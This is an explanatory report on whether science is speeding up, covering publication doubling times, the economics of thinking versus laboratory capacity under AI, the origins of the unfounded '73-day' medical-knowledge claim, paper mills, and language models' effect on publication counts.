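# Is science speeding up, and is it short of scientists or of laboratories?

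## What it means for science to grow faster and for an input to run short

Two fields study the growth of science. Scientometricians count papers, authors and citations. Economists of innovation compare the effort that goes into research with its results, such as faster computer chips, larger harvests or longer lives. Both want to know whether science is speeding up and what sets its pace. Research needs people to do the thinking and access to the physical world, including microscopes, reagents, mice, patients and telescope time. Training more scientists should help if people are scarce, but if equipment is scarce, the new scientists will have to wait to use it.

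AI has made the question more pressing, because AI systems supply thinking cheaply but do not, on their own, supply mice or telescopes. Some people expect AI to have a barely noticeable effect on the pace of science, while Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, forecasts that it will compress up to a century of progress in biology into a decade or less. Much of the disagreement arises because people use a few words loosely and put different numbers into two short formulas.

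### Papers and knowledge

Papers are the easiest thing to count, but their number is a poor measure of knowledge. A paper that reports a new class of drug counts the same as one that repeats a known result on a slightly different sample, or one that is wrong.

Milojević, in *Quantifying the “cognitive extent” of science and how it has changed*, an essay for the OECD, tried to measure how much ground scientific papers cover. The measure is the number of different phrases in each batch of 10,000 taken from the titles of journal articles (about 3,000 articles per batch). Between 1900 and 2020 the yearly number of papers grew roughly exponentially, and since the mid-1970s it has doubled every 15 years. The variety of phrases grew only linearly, and from 2004 it slowed and in some years stalled. A batch of 10,000 phrases can never hold more than 10,000 different ones, so this measure could not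 have kept up with exponential growth whatever scientists had discovered. The slowdown after 2004 is more informative, but it concerns the range of topics in titles, and scientists can learn a great deal about an old topic.

Knowledge also has to be true. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, separates candidate knowledge from validated knowledge. Validation means testing whether an idea is true, by experiment, trial or proof check. If a machine drafts a million plausible hypotheses overnight, it has added a million candidates, but it adds nothing to validated knowledge until somebody tests one.

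### Flow, stock and doubling time

The results scientists produce in a year are a flow, and all the results they have produced so far are a stock. A claim that "knowledge doubles" every so many years could be about either.

The doubling time is the number of years a quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth. For a quantity that grows by a fraction g each year, it is

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

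where ln is the natural logarithm. One long-run estimate for scientific publications puts growth at 4.1% a year. With g = 0.041 the formula gives 17.3 years.

A field that publishes 1,000 papers this year and grows by 4.1% a year will publish 41 more next year. In a little over 17 years it will publish 2,000 a year, and the increase the year after will be 82. This feels like acceleration to people in the field, but any steady exponential growth adds more each year while its doubling time stays the same. "Science is growing faster" therefore has to mean that the doubling time is getting shorter.

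Once the flow of new papers has grown at 4.1% a year for long enough, the stock grows at 4.1% too, and about half of all the papers ever published came out in the last 17 years. The same would have been true two generations ago, so it is not evidence of a recent burst of growth. If the flow stops growing, the stock still rises but takes longer to double each time. For example, a stock of 100 results that gains 4 a year needs 25 years to reach 200 and another 50 to reach 400.

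The choice between stock and flow even decides whether scientists look more or less productive. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, use a standard equation from the economics of growth, in which A is the stock of ideas, Ȧ the yearly flow of new ones and S the number of scientists. Research productivity, ω, is the growth rate of the stock divided by the number of scientists:

ω = (Ȧ/A) / S

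Suppose that 10 scientists add 4 results a year to a stock of 100. A generation later, 20 scientists add 12 a year to a stock of 400. Each scientist now produces 0.6 results a year, up from 0.4. But the stock's annual growth rate has fallen from 4% to 3% while the number of scientists has doubled. Research productivity, measured as the growth rate per scientist, has therefore fallen from 0.4% to 0.15%. Agrawal and colleagues call this measure demanding but use it for consistency with earlier work. They grant that where output per scientist is rising, ideas are in an important sense getting easier to find, even while research productivity falls.

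### Inputs, and what a surplus of scientists proves

In this report, "thinking" means the part of research that people do in their heads or on a computer: reading, choosing questions, designing experiments and interpreting results. "Laboratory capacity" means everything needed to get an answer from the physical world, including equipment, materials, animals, patients, instrument time and the labor of running experiments. Money buys both, so a shortage of money can easily look like a shortage of one of them. One person can also supply both, such as a doctoral student who pipettes all morning and reads all afternoon.

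The marginal product of an input is the extra output gained from one more unit of it while the other inputs stay fixed. DeBardeleben writes that expert time limits every part of scientific work today, which in effect claims that the marginal product of scientists is high, but he offers no measurement of it. Marginal product is hard to measure, and the most visible evidence, the number of scientists looking for work, is a bad guide to it.

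The number of qualified people who apply for research posts does not show how much another scientist would discover. Suppose a research institute has 3 million dollars a year, and each post costs 200,000 in salary and 100,000 in bench costs. The institute can fund ten posts, so if forty qualified people apply, thirty are turned away. The same thirty would be turned away whether an eleventh scientist would make a discovery every year or spend the year waiting to use the centrifuge, because the budget fixes the number of posts.

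"Too many scientists" can mean an oversupply, with more qualified people than posts and grants, or it can mean that an extra scientist would add nothing to the results (a marginal product of zero). Either can be true without the other. For example, an institute may have exactly enough applicants to fill its posts but so few instruments that its tenth scientist adds nothing. An oversupply is weak evidence about marginal product, because institutes that hire the best applicants first leave weaker ones waiting. But measuring marginal product requires adding or removing scientists while the equipment stays the same, and seeing how the results change.

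### How much faster thinking shortens a project

Suppose now that thinking becomes much faster and laboratory capacity stays where it is. For a single project the arithmetic is short:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of project time spent on thinking, and k is how many times faster the thinking becomes. The laboratory part takes as long as before, while the thinking part shrinks to s/k. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

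Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, consider a hypothetical 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of laboratory work. If the cognitive work went 100 times faster, the project would still take 12.2 months, about a third of the original time. Doubling the speed of cognitive work achieves half of the possible saving, cutting the project to 24 months. Even infinitely fast cognitive work would save only another 12 months.

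The overall speed-up depends almost entirely on s, the share of a project's time spent on the tasks that get faster. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman supposes that reading and hypothesis generation take 5% of a project's time, so making them a hundred times faster would save less than 5% of the total. Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers, who put cognitive tasks at 73% of the time on projects they had led. At that share, speeding up cognitive tasks could make a project at most about 3.7 times as fast.

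These shares measure different things. Hebenstreit and colleagues class every task except running the experiment as cognitive, including ethics approval and publication, so their 73% includes time a manuscript spends waiting for a reviewer. They cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on a review. Faster thinking shortens those six hours, but the rest of the 17 weeks shrinks only if journals change how they work. The 73% is therefore too high as a share for thinking alone, and Blekhman's 5% leaves out analysis, interpretation and writing.

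The formula also gives the length of one project, not the amount of science done in a year. If several teams share an instrument that already runs day and night, thinking faster brings them back to it sooner, but they wait longer for their turn and the instrument completes the same number of experiments. Faster thinking raises yearly output only if the instrument had been idle while its users wrote up their results.

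### How much more thinking adds to output

For yearly output, economists use a function that mixes two inputs:

Y = (aT^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, T is thinking and K is laboratory capacity. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of thinking. The number ρ, which is at most 1, sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually restate it as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). When this elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input caps output. Inputs with a low elasticity are complements, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats how strongly inputs complement each other as the test of whether one can become a bottleneck.

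With a = 0.5 and one unit of each input, output is 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the function reduces to Y = 2T/(T + 1) as long as K stays at 1. A hundredfold increase in thinking then raises output to only 1.98, and no amount of thinking can raise it above 2. The marginal product of thinking falls from 0.5 to about 0.0002 over that hundredfold increase, though it never reaches zero. At an elasticity of 1 (the limit as ρ approaches 0), the function becomes the square root of T times K. The same increase in thinking then gives ten times the output, and output has no cap.

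| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 2× thinking | With 10× | With 100× | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 30.25 | no limit |

The rows hardly differ if the amount of thinking only doubles, so the elasticity matters mainly to people who expect AI to increase it far more, such as a hundredfold.

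Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, points out that Amdahl's law is the case with ρ = −1. The project formula and the output formula then coincide, with s in place of a and k in place of T. He also argues that research is close to this case. An earlier study that he co-wrote estimated the parameter in hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found that inputs were complements in seemingly all of them, with a median near −1. That study varied the people on a team and left out their machines, so it is only indirect evidence about how thinking and laboratory capacity combine. Jones also argues from history that computers made regression analysis faster by many orders of magnitude, but economics did not speed up to match.

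*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes an elasticity of 1 instead, with a weight of 0.7 on thinking because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. A hundredfold increase in thinking then multiplies research effort by about 25. With the same weight but an elasticity of 0.5, it multiplies research effort by about 3.3. The spending share can't show which elasticity is right, because it determines only the weight. Direct estimates of the elasticity are rare and fragile. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity between thinking and computing power in AI research and gets roughly zero in one model, but the result depends heavily on the choice of model.

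Holding capacity fixed is also an assumption, because laboratories can move money between inputs. In one of Jones's examples, research machines take a third of the budget and become infinitely productive. With an elasticity of 0.5 and all other spending unchanged, progress would speed up 1.5 times. But the laboratory could then spend the machines' third of the budget on everything else, which would grow by half and raise the speedup to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times. By the same reasoning, if thinking and laboratory capacity each take half of the budget, unlimited thinking could speed up progress 4 times instead of 2. This works only if laboratories can buy more capacity at the old price, as Jones assumes. That may be true of pipettes, but a laboratory can't buy a second space telescope off the shelf.

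### Better experiments from the same bench

Both formulas treat all experiments as equally good, but better thinking may change which ones scientists run. Agrawal and colleagues express research productivity as the product of four factors: productivity in generating questions, generating ideas, designing what to test, and testing. The third is γ, the chance that a given test succeeds, and the fourth is δ, the number of tests a scientist can perform per unit of time. Thinking can raise γ even though laboratory capacity limits δ.

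Suppose a laboratory can test 200 molecules a year against a protein, and one in a hundred binds, giving two hits a year. If better predictions raise the success rate to one in ten, the same laboratory gets twenty. In the output formula, this has the same effect as a tenfold increase in K, so the cap rises from 2 to 20. Any cap on how much extra thinking can raise output therefore depends on an assumption about the yield of experiments, usually that it stays the same.

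The yield is a probability, so a field in which half of all tests already succeed can at most double it, while a field in which one in a thousand succeeds could raise it up to a thousandfold. Raising it also takes data. DeBardeleben notes that a simulation can rule out candidates only as far as measurements have shown where to trust it, so today's better guesses depend on earlier laboratory work. He imagines a search for a material that survives an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, simulations cut them to 40, and the programme picks six to synthesise, but only two of the six fit into the instrument schedule.

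## The claim that medical knowledge doubles every 73 days

Medical teachers often repeat that medical knowledge doubles every 73 days. If they were right, medicine would be accelerating in the strict sense, because the doubling time would have fallen sharply within one lifetime. The usual source is *Challenges and Opportunities Facing Medical Education* (Densen, 2011), the printed version of a 12-minute talk on reorganising the medical curriculum. Densen, of the University of Iowa, put the doubling time at 50 years in 1950, 7 years in 1980 and 3.5 years in 2010, and projected that it would be 0.2 years, or 73 days, in 2020.

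He cites no source for any of these four numbers. He also doesn't define medical knowledge or explain how anyone could have measured the amount in 1950. The 73 days is 0.2 × 365, so it probably came from an estimate of "a fifth of a year" and is less precise than it looks.

The numbers are also inconsistent. Densen writes that students who graduate in 2020 will experience four doublings, and that what they learned in their first three years will be 6% (about a sixteenth) of what is known at the end of the decade. Four doublings in ten years means an average doubling time of 2.5 years. But if the doubling time had fallen in a straight line from 3.5 years in 2010 to 0.2 in 2020, knowledge would have doubled almost nine times, growing about 400-fold, and the 6% would be about 0.25%. If the doubling time had fallen by the same percentage each year, there would have been more than 16 doublings.

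### Where the number came from

The figure is older than Densen's talk. *Knowledge Doubling Time & Singularity?* (Mann, 2002), a post to an internet mailing list, quotes a table by Norman W. Edmund, who was promoting a standard version of the scientific method. The table ends with the projection that by 2020 knowledge will double every 73 days. Edmund meant all knowledge, not just medical knowledge, and credited the numbers to a 1992 conference on teacher education. The post is third-hand evidence about the conference, but it shows that people were already pairing 73 days with the year 2020 nine years before Densen's paper appeared.

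The early part of Edmund's table matches a still older series. In a 1973 study for the OECD, the economist Georges Anderla counted everything known in AD 1 as one unit of knowledge and put the first three doublings at 1500, 1750 and 1900. *Robert Anton Wilson's "Jumping Jesus Phenomenon"* (2016), a post on the blog Overweening Generalist, traces how the series reached a wider public. Alvin Silverstein retold it in a 1979 book about human immortality, and the writer Robert Anton Wilson then renamed the unit a "Jesus". According to WordDisk's *Georges Anderla*, an encyclopedia entry flagged for missing citations, the later doublings took 50, 10, 7 and 6 years, which makes 128 units by 1973. The choice of unit doesn't affect the doubling times, but neither account explains how Anderla decided that humanity knew twice as much in 1500 as in AD 1.

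| Period | Anderla, all knowledge | Edmund, all knowledge | Densen, medical knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750–1900 | 150 years | 150 years | – |
| 1900–1950 | 50 years | 50 years | 50 years (in 1950) |
| 1950–1960 | 10 years | 10 years | – |
| 1960–1967 | 7 years | 5 years | – |
| 1967–1973 | 6 years | 5 years | – |
| 1980 | – | 5 years | 7 years |
| 2010 | – | – | 3.5 years |
| 2020 (projected) | – | 73 days | 73 days |

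The most likely history is that, in or before 1992, somebody extended Anderla's series to 2020, and other people later applied the result to medicine. This is my best reconstruction, and it isn't certain enough for a scholarly footnote.

This is an inference from matching numbers. Densen names neither man, and his values for 1980 and 2010 appear in neither list. By 2018, though, the general series had been mixed with Densen's. MedCity News' *What needs to change in medical education to prepare clinicians* (2018), a report on a speech by the pediatrician Michael Pitt, gives doubling times for medical knowledge of 50 years in 1950, 10 years in 1960 and under three months in 2020. The 10-year figure comes from the general series, since Densen gives no value for 1960. Pitt told his audience that students starting that year would see as many as 20 doublings, a millionfold increase.

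Other retellings credit the inventor Buckminster Fuller. According to *Knowledge Doubling Every 12 Months, Soon to be Every 12 Hours* (2014), a repost of a 2013 article, Fuller's "Knowledge Doubling Curve" shows human knowledge doubling every century until 1900 and every 25 years by the end of the Second World War. The article adds newer doubling times of 18 months for clinical knowledge and 13 months for human knowledge on average, and credits IBM with a prediction that the time will fall to 12 hours. Learning Guild's *Marc My Words* prints the curve with IBM's predictions added at the end, and Arizona State University's *Velocity of Change* (2018) put the same numbers on slides for a public event.

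The 73-day figure probably did not come from Fuller's curve. For around 1950, the curve gives a doubling time of 25 years, while Densen gives 50 years, and none of the later additions to the curve match his numbers. The 12-hour doubling time is impossible. Starting from a single fact, a body of knowledge that doubled every 12 hours would contain more facts than there are atoms in the observable universe in under five months.

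### How it spread

In *Medical misinformation and “The Bellman’s Fallacy” in the Internet Era*, Tabor, a physician who has worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, describes searching Google in August 2023 for the doubling time of medical information. He found 20 relevant results, and 19 gave the 73-day figure. Fourteen of those cited Densen and five cited no source. Tabor points out that Densen provided no evidence, and he attributes all 19 to Densen's paper. Edmund's table makes that less certain for the five without a reference, but it doesn't support the claim, because Edmund's projection also came without data.

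Tabor also found the claim in a 2023 *New England Journal of Medicine* review, which gave the date as 2010 instead of 2020. Other papers present the projection as an observation. *Precision education* states that the doubling time fell to about 73 days in 2021. *The Rare Bone Disease TeleECHO Program* tells doctors that what students learned in their first three years a decade ago is only 6% of what is known today. Neither passage gives a count of anything in 2020 or 2021.

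### What a 73-day doubling would look like

If medical knowledge doubled every 73 days, it would double five times a year. It would grow to 32 times its original amount after one year, about 1,000 times after two and about a billion times after six.

Nobody can count medical knowledge directly, but *The augmented physician* restates the series as a claim about the volume of indexed medical literature, which can be checked. PubMed, the index run by the US National Library of Medicine, holds roughly 40 million records and gains about 1.6 million a year, a growth rate of 4%. The formula from the previous section gives a doubling time of 17.7 years at that rate. The doubling time would be 19 years with 1.5 million additions a year and 16 years with 1.8 million. PubMed passed 20 million records in 2010, so its last doubling took about 15 years.

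If PubMed doubled every 73 days, it would gain 1.24 billion records in the next year, or 3.4 million a day, about as many as it actually adds in two years. Even Densen's doubling time of 3.5 years for 2010 is far too short for papers, since at that rate PubMed would have passed 300 million records by 2024.

Neighbouring fields seem to grow at a similar rate. *Chemical Abstracts*, the main index of chemistry, took 17 years to double, from 9.9 million items in 1983 to 19.8 million in 2000. PubMed's 4% growth rate is also close to the long-run rate for scientific papers as a whole.

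The number of papers in a small enough part of medicine can double in 73 days for a while. When a new disease appears, ten papers in January can easily become twenty by mid-March. This is little evidence of how fast medicine as a whole is growing, since its next doubling needs another 40 million papers.

### Trials, reviews and how long findings last

PubMed overcounts medical knowledge because it includes letters, editorials and papers that no doctor will ever use. According to *The augmented physician*, much of the growth consists of small refinements, exploratory findings and studies of variable quality, while the basic approach to conditions such as diabetes or acute chest pain stays stable for long periods.

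Clinical trials are closer to knowledge that a doctor can use, and so are systematic reviews, which gather and weigh all the studies on one question. Bastian, Glasziou and Chalmers put their count in the title of a 2010 paper, *Seventy-Five Trials and Eleven Systematic Reviews a Day*. Hoffmann and colleagues did the same in 2021 with *Nearly 80 systematic reviews were published each day*, which covered 2000 to 2019. The two groups counted differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the daily number of reviews rose about sevenfold in roughly a decade, doubling every three to four years.

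This growth is real and rapid, but more than 15 times slower than a doubling every 73 days. It is also growth in summaries of existing trials. A systematic review treats no new patients, and several teams can review the same trials. New trials need patients, staff and money. If the 75 trials a day had doubled every 73 days, there would have been 2,400 a day after one year and about 77,000 a day after two. At 100 patients per trial, researchers would then have had to recruit almost 8 million new patients every day. Meanwhile, new medicines affect patients more directly than trials do, and the number produced per research dollar fell for decades.

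In a 2007 study, Shojania and colleagues followed 100 systematic reviews. *The relationship between assessment methods and self-directed learning readiness in medical education* reports that the findings stayed relevant for about 5.5 years before a change that mattered to clinicians. If medical knowledge doubled every 73 days, it would grow more than a hundred-millionfold in that time. This is not strictly a contradiction, because new knowledge can accumulate without overturning the old, but it would be strange for a typical review to stay relevant for five years amid so much new knowledge.

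A 73-day doubling would also mean that 97% of medical knowledge was less than a year old. Publications that drew evenly on all medical knowledge would cite almost nothing older, but those that repeat the claim in the 2020s still cite a paper from 2011.

### Why doctors feel overwhelmed

The claim probably survives because doctors can't keep up with the literature, so a number that describes explosive growth sounds plausible to them. But overload depends on how much is published compared with how much a person can read, and doctors would be overloaded even if the rate of publication had stopped rising. Reading 75 trial reports a day at ten minutes each would take 12.5 hours, which would be just as impossible if the number had been 75 a day for fifty years.

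Even a constant flow of papers can feel like growth. If 20 relevant papers appear each week and a doctor reads five, the unread pile reaches 780 after one year and 1,560 after two. The pile has doubled, although the number of new papers per week stayed the same.

Doctors also struggle to keep up with the literature because they have too little time to read. *Barriers and facilitators to program directors' use of the medical education literature* reports interviews with the doctors who run residency training. They said clinical and administrative duties kept them from keeping up, and some found the field's vocabulary unfamiliar. The interviews were about research on teaching rather than treatment, but the same duties take time from any other reading. More protected time would relieve this kind of overload even if the number of papers stayed the same.

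Doctors are still right that the literature has grown. *The relationship between assessment methods and self-directed learning readiness in medical education* puts the average physician's career at 30 years. If the number of new papers per year grows at a steady 4%, it more than triples over that time, so a doctor near retirement remembers a much smaller literature.

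## Scientific papers and scientists, counted since 1650

Counts for science as a whole go back much further than PubMed's, to the first scientific journals in the 1660s. The best-known are by Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian of science. In a 1951 paper, Price counted the publications on determinants and matrices, a branch of algebra, and found that their total number had doubled every 11.8 years between 1760 and 1880. His 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science* claimed that all of science grew in the same way, doubling every 10 to 15 years. According to Pendlebury's *Science's Go-Go Growth*, Price measured this growth by the number of journals and thought it had held since the early 18th century.

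Growth over the whole record must have been a little slower. *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, a later reissue of the book, puts the growth in the size of science at five orders of magnitude, or about a hundred-thousandfold, in three centuries. That takes 16.6 doublings, or one every 18 years. Doubling every 10 years would have multiplied the size of science by about a billion.

Price did not think that this could last. If the number of scientists keeps growing faster than the population, there will eventually be more scientists than people. He expected growth to follow a logistic curve instead, in which

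growth rate = b × (1 − N/C)

Here N is the size of science, C is its ceiling and b is the growth rate at the start. When science reaches half its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen to half of b, and growth stops near the ceiling. Price predicted a "scientific doomsday", with fewer discoveries and serious economic damage.

It hasn't happened. In *Is More Science Really Less Science?*, Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025) say that mainstream journals now publish more than 3.5 million papers a year in science, engineering and medicine. They argue that Price missed the worldwide expansion of universities, which kept raising C in the formula by adding research capacity and opening new specialties.

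### Why one method gives 8% and another 4%

Bornmann and Mutz (2014) give the fastest modern estimate in *Growth rates of modern science*. No database covered the early centuries well, so they counted citations instead of papers. They took 38.5 million publications from 1980 to 2012 in Web of Science, a selective index of journals, and sorted the 756 million references in them by the year of the cited work. A 2005 article that cites a paper from 1905 adds one to the count for 1905.

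The resulting curve has three rising stretches. The number of cited references grew by 0.45% a year until about 1753, by 2.35% until 1926 and by 8.13% until 2000. At the last rate, it doubles every 8.9 years. When Bornmann and Mutz used only the references in publications from 2012, they got 9.2% for the last stretch. The claim that science grows by 8 to 9% a year comes from these two estimates.

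The same study also counted the publications themselves from 1980 to 2012 and found growth of only 2.96% a year, a doubling time of 23.7 years. Much of the difference probably comes from scientists' preference for citing recent work, which Bornmann and Mutz acknowledge as a bias. If the number of papers never changed, but scientists cited each year's papers 5% more often than those from the year before, the count of cited references would still grow by 5% a year. If papers really grew by 2.96%, the count would grow by 8.1%, because 1.05 × 1.0296 = 1.081. I chose the 5% to fit, but it isn't extreme, since it means that citations to a paper take 14 years to fall by half.

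Bornmann and Mutz suspect that Web of Science also missed much of the literature, in which case 2.96% could be too low. But an index can grow faster than science when its owner adds journals that already existed. The two cite a study by Michels and Schmoch, who found that the number of articles in the index rose by 34% between 2000 and 2008, but that only 17 percentage points of this came from the growth of science and the rest from wider coverage.

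Even this inflated method gives the medical and health sciences a doubling time of 7.8 years, not 73 days.

### Four databases and four periods

Two newer databases, Dimensions (from 1665) and Microsoft Academic (from 1800), made it possible to count early papers directly. In *Growth rates of modern science*, a second study with the same main title, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) combined these databases with Web of Science and Scopus, a broader index owned by the publisher Elsevier. They fitted one model to all four, using the longer series to estimate the missing early years of the shorter ones. This gave the 4.10% growth rate and 17.3-year doubling time reported in the first section.

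That rate is far below 8% because the new study counted papers rather than citations, so ageing could not inflate it. It is above 2.96% because the study covers three and a half centuries and draws on broader databases. It also describes growth in the total stock of publications, because Bornmann and colleagues added up all publications to date before fitting the curve.

A single rate fits the record poorly, however. Bornmann and colleagues got a much better fit by letting the rate change at a few dates, which the model itself chose. Bornmann and colleagues give these doubling times:

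| Period | All publications | Life sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 24.5 years (to 1809) | 17.0 years (to 1808) |
| Second | 12.6 years (1809–1881) | 8.8 years (1808–1848) |
| Third | 18.7 years (1881–1952) | 15.2 years (1848–1940) |
| Latest | 14.0 years (1952–2018) | 14.8 years (1940–2018) |

Publications as a whole have grown faster in the latest period than in the one before it, which included two world wars and the Great Depression, but more slowly than in most of the 19th century. In the life sciences, the change in doubling time from 15.2 to 14.8 years is much smaller than the margin of error, so there is no sign that growth has sped up since the middle of the 19th century. The physical and technical sciences have grown somewhat faster since the Second World War, with a doubling time of about 12 years.

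The strongest evidence against a recent acceleration is that the model fits the whole period from 1952 to 2018 with one growth rate, 5.08% a year, and no further breaks. The number of papers grew quickly, but its doubling time did not get shorter.

A stock responds slowly, though, so this method could miss a recent change. If the stock and the yearly flow were both growing by 5% a year and the flow's growth then jumped to 7%, the stock would still be growing by less than 5.5% a year five years later. Yearly counts are a better guide to the last decade.

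Bornmann and colleagues also tested Price's logistic curve against simple exponential growth, and the exponential fitted the total number of publications better. This rules out a plateau in the past but is little help in predicting one in the future, because a logistic curve looks almost exponential until it gets fairly close to its ceiling.

### The count up to 2024

The National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026*, a report to the US president and Congress, puts world output at 3.5 million articles in 2024. An earlier edition gave 3.3 million for 2022. These figures suggest growth of 3% a year and a doubling time of almost 24 years, which would be a marked slowdown.

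The comparison is misleading, because the statisticians revise old years whenever they update the data. *Discovery* (2026), from NCSES, the federal statistics center that prepares these reports, has a consistent series. It shows the number of articles growing 4.3% a year, from 3.24 million in 2022 to 3.53 million in 2024.

In *The strain on scientific publishing*, Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues report much faster growth, with 47% more articles in 2022 than in 2016. The NCSES series rises by 39% over the same six years. The table shows both as yearly rates.

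| Series and years | Total growth | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSES, 2014–2018 | 15% | 3.6% | 19.8 years |
| NCSES, 2018–2022 | 28% | 6.4% | 11.1 years |
| NCSES, 2022–2024 | 9% | 4.3% | 16.3 years |
| NCSES, 2014–2024 | 61% | 4.9% | 14.6 years |
| NCSES, 2016–2022 | 39% | 5.6% | 12.7 years |
| Hanson and colleagues, 2016–2022 | 47% | 6.6% | 10.8 years |

Filtering explains little of the gap between 39% and 47%. NCSES starts from Scopus and removes journals and conference papers that lack proper peer review or are under suspicion of editorial misconduct. NCSES's *Technical Appendix* (2026) shows that this removes 5% to 9% of articles each year, including 13% of India's articles and 21% of those in materials science. The filter removed a similar share in 2016 and 2022, so if I put the removed articles back, growth over the six years rises by less than one percentage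 point.

Differences in coverage must therefore account for most of the gap. Hanson and colleagues count only articles in journals that appear in both Scopus and Web of Science, while NCSES also counts conference papers, and the pandemic disrupted conferences in 2020 and 2021. If a fifth of the NCSES total in 2016 was conference papers and their number then stayed flat, journal articles would have had to grow by 48% to produce the later NCSES total, almost exactly the growth that Hanson and colleagues found. The one-fifth share is a guess, but the calculation shows that both counts could be right.

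Over the whole decade, the doubling time was 14.6 years, about the same as the average since 1952. Science appeared to be accelerating from 2018 to 2022, when the doubling time fell from almost 20 years to 11, but it then rose again to 16.

Price's plateau does appear in some countries. Between 2014 and 2024, output grew by less than 3% in the United States and fell by 5% in Japan. Output almost tripled in both China and India, which together supplied 65% of the world's growth. In the rest of the world, the number of articles grew by 2.4% a year, a rate that doubles it in 29 years. The world total kept its pace because large countries joined in as the older scientific powers levelled off. Few countries of that size are left, so the world total may still level off, though later than Price predicted.

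### More papers per scientist, or more scientists?

A growing number of papers could mean that each scientist publishes more or that there are more scientists. UNESCO's *Science Report* of 2021 put the number of researchers worldwide at 8.85 million in 2018, up 13.7% from 2014. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on research count as one. The number grew by 3.3% a year, and at that rate it doubles in about 22 years. Growth was nearly the same from 2007 to 2013, according to the previous edition.

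The NCSES count of articles rose by 15% between 2014 and 2018, but the number of articles per 100 researchers was about 28 in both years. This suggests that the growth in papers came almost entirely from the growth in researchers. The ratio itself means little, because many of these researchers work in companies and rarely publish.

A longer record supports this. In 2016, Fanelli and Larivière published an analysis of more than 40,000 scientists whose first papers appeared between 1900 and 1998. Scientists put their names on more papers over time, especially in recent decades, but they also had more co-authors. When Fanelli and Larivière divided the credit for each paper among its authors, they found that scientists' publication rate had not risen overall and had mostly declined.

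Hanson and colleagues disagree about recent years. They write that the number of articles has outpaced the "limited growth—if any" in practising scientists, and that the workload per scientist has therefore increased dramatically. The UNESCO figures for 2014 to 2018 don't support this. Hanson and colleagues also refer to the training of new researchers, but the number of researchers can keep growing while the number of new graduates stays flat.

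They may well be right about the years after 2018. The number of articles rose by 40% between 2018 and 2024. If the number of researchers kept growing by 3.3% a year, it rose by only 21%, and there are now about 33 articles per 100 researchers. This estimate relies on an old trend, not a new count of researchers. China alone could change the result, because it has been expanding its research workforce as well as its output.

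None of this settles how much each researcher discovers, which requires a measure of results instead of papers.

### Special issues and paper mills

Part of the recent growth comes from changes in publishing. Under the "gold open access" model, authors pay a fee for each article, so a publisher's revenue rises with every article it accepts. Scientists also want more publications, because universities and funders use them to decide whom to hire and support.

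Hanson and colleagues found that some publishers grew by hosting special issues, in which papers were accepted sooner after submission. A special issue is a collection of articles on a theme, often under a guest editor. MDPI and Frontiers, two publishers known for this model, also run very large journals. Hanson and colleagues' totals for 2016 to 2022 give an average of about 790 articles a year per MDPI journal and about 960 per Frontiers journal, compared with 270 per Elsevier journal.

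An article in a special issue can report good research. Its effect on the count of papers depends on what the scientists would have done without the guest editor's invitation. An invitation can add to both the count and knowledge by prompting a team to publish a sound result it would otherwise have left unpublished, but if the team just splits one finding into two papers, only the count grows.

Paper mills, organisations that produce fraudulent papers and sell places on the author lists, are a clearer case. Richardson and colleagues reported in 2025 that the output of suspected paper mills doubles every 1.5 years, or grows 59% a year. They relied on papers that had already attracted suspicion, so some of the rise may reflect better detection.

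In 2023 *Nature* reported an estimate that 1.5 to 2% of papers from 2022 closely resembled paper-mill products. If the share was 2%, growth of 59% in these papers would add 1.2 percentage points to the growth of the whole literature in the following year. Total growth is about 5%, so most of it would still come from other papers. If the mills kept up this pace for six years while honest output grew by 5% a year, they would be producing about a fifth of all papers.

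NCSES warns that paper mills and AI-generated results complicate simple counts, so it also reports the articles in the top 1% by citations. This measure helps compare countries, but it can't show whether science as a whole is speeding up, because 1% of all articles are in the top 1% every year.

### What AI has done to the count

Language models make papers quicker to write, though they may not speed up the research behind them. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of machine-assisted writing in about two million manuscripts on three preprint servers, where scientists post papers before peer review. They then compared authors' output before and after their first manuscript with such signs. Output rose by about a third on arXiv, which mainly serves physics, mathematics and computer science, and by more than half on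 bioRxiv, for biology, and SSRN, for the social sciences. The increase was especially large for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, who probably save the most time on writing in English.

Some of this increase may come from timing. A scientist with three finished projects has more reason to try a writing tool, and would have posted more papers that year anyway. The study also found that good prose had become a less reliable sign of quality. Among manuscripts without signs of machine assistance, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a journal or at a conference, but among manuscripts with such signs, they were less likely to be.

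Even if the whole effect is real, faster writing raises output once and speeds up its growth only while scientists are adopting the tools. Suppose half of all scientists adopt them over three years and each then publishes a third more. Total output would rise by an extra 17%, or about 5% a year. Added to the usual 5%, this would make the doubling time seem to fall from 14 years to about seven, but it would return to 14 after the third year. The NCSES series shows no jump that large up to 2024. It grew by 1.5% in 2023 and 7.3% in 2024, and one strong year after a weak one is little evidence of an effect. Journals also take months to review a manuscript, so an effect on preprints in 2024 might not appear in the journal count until later.

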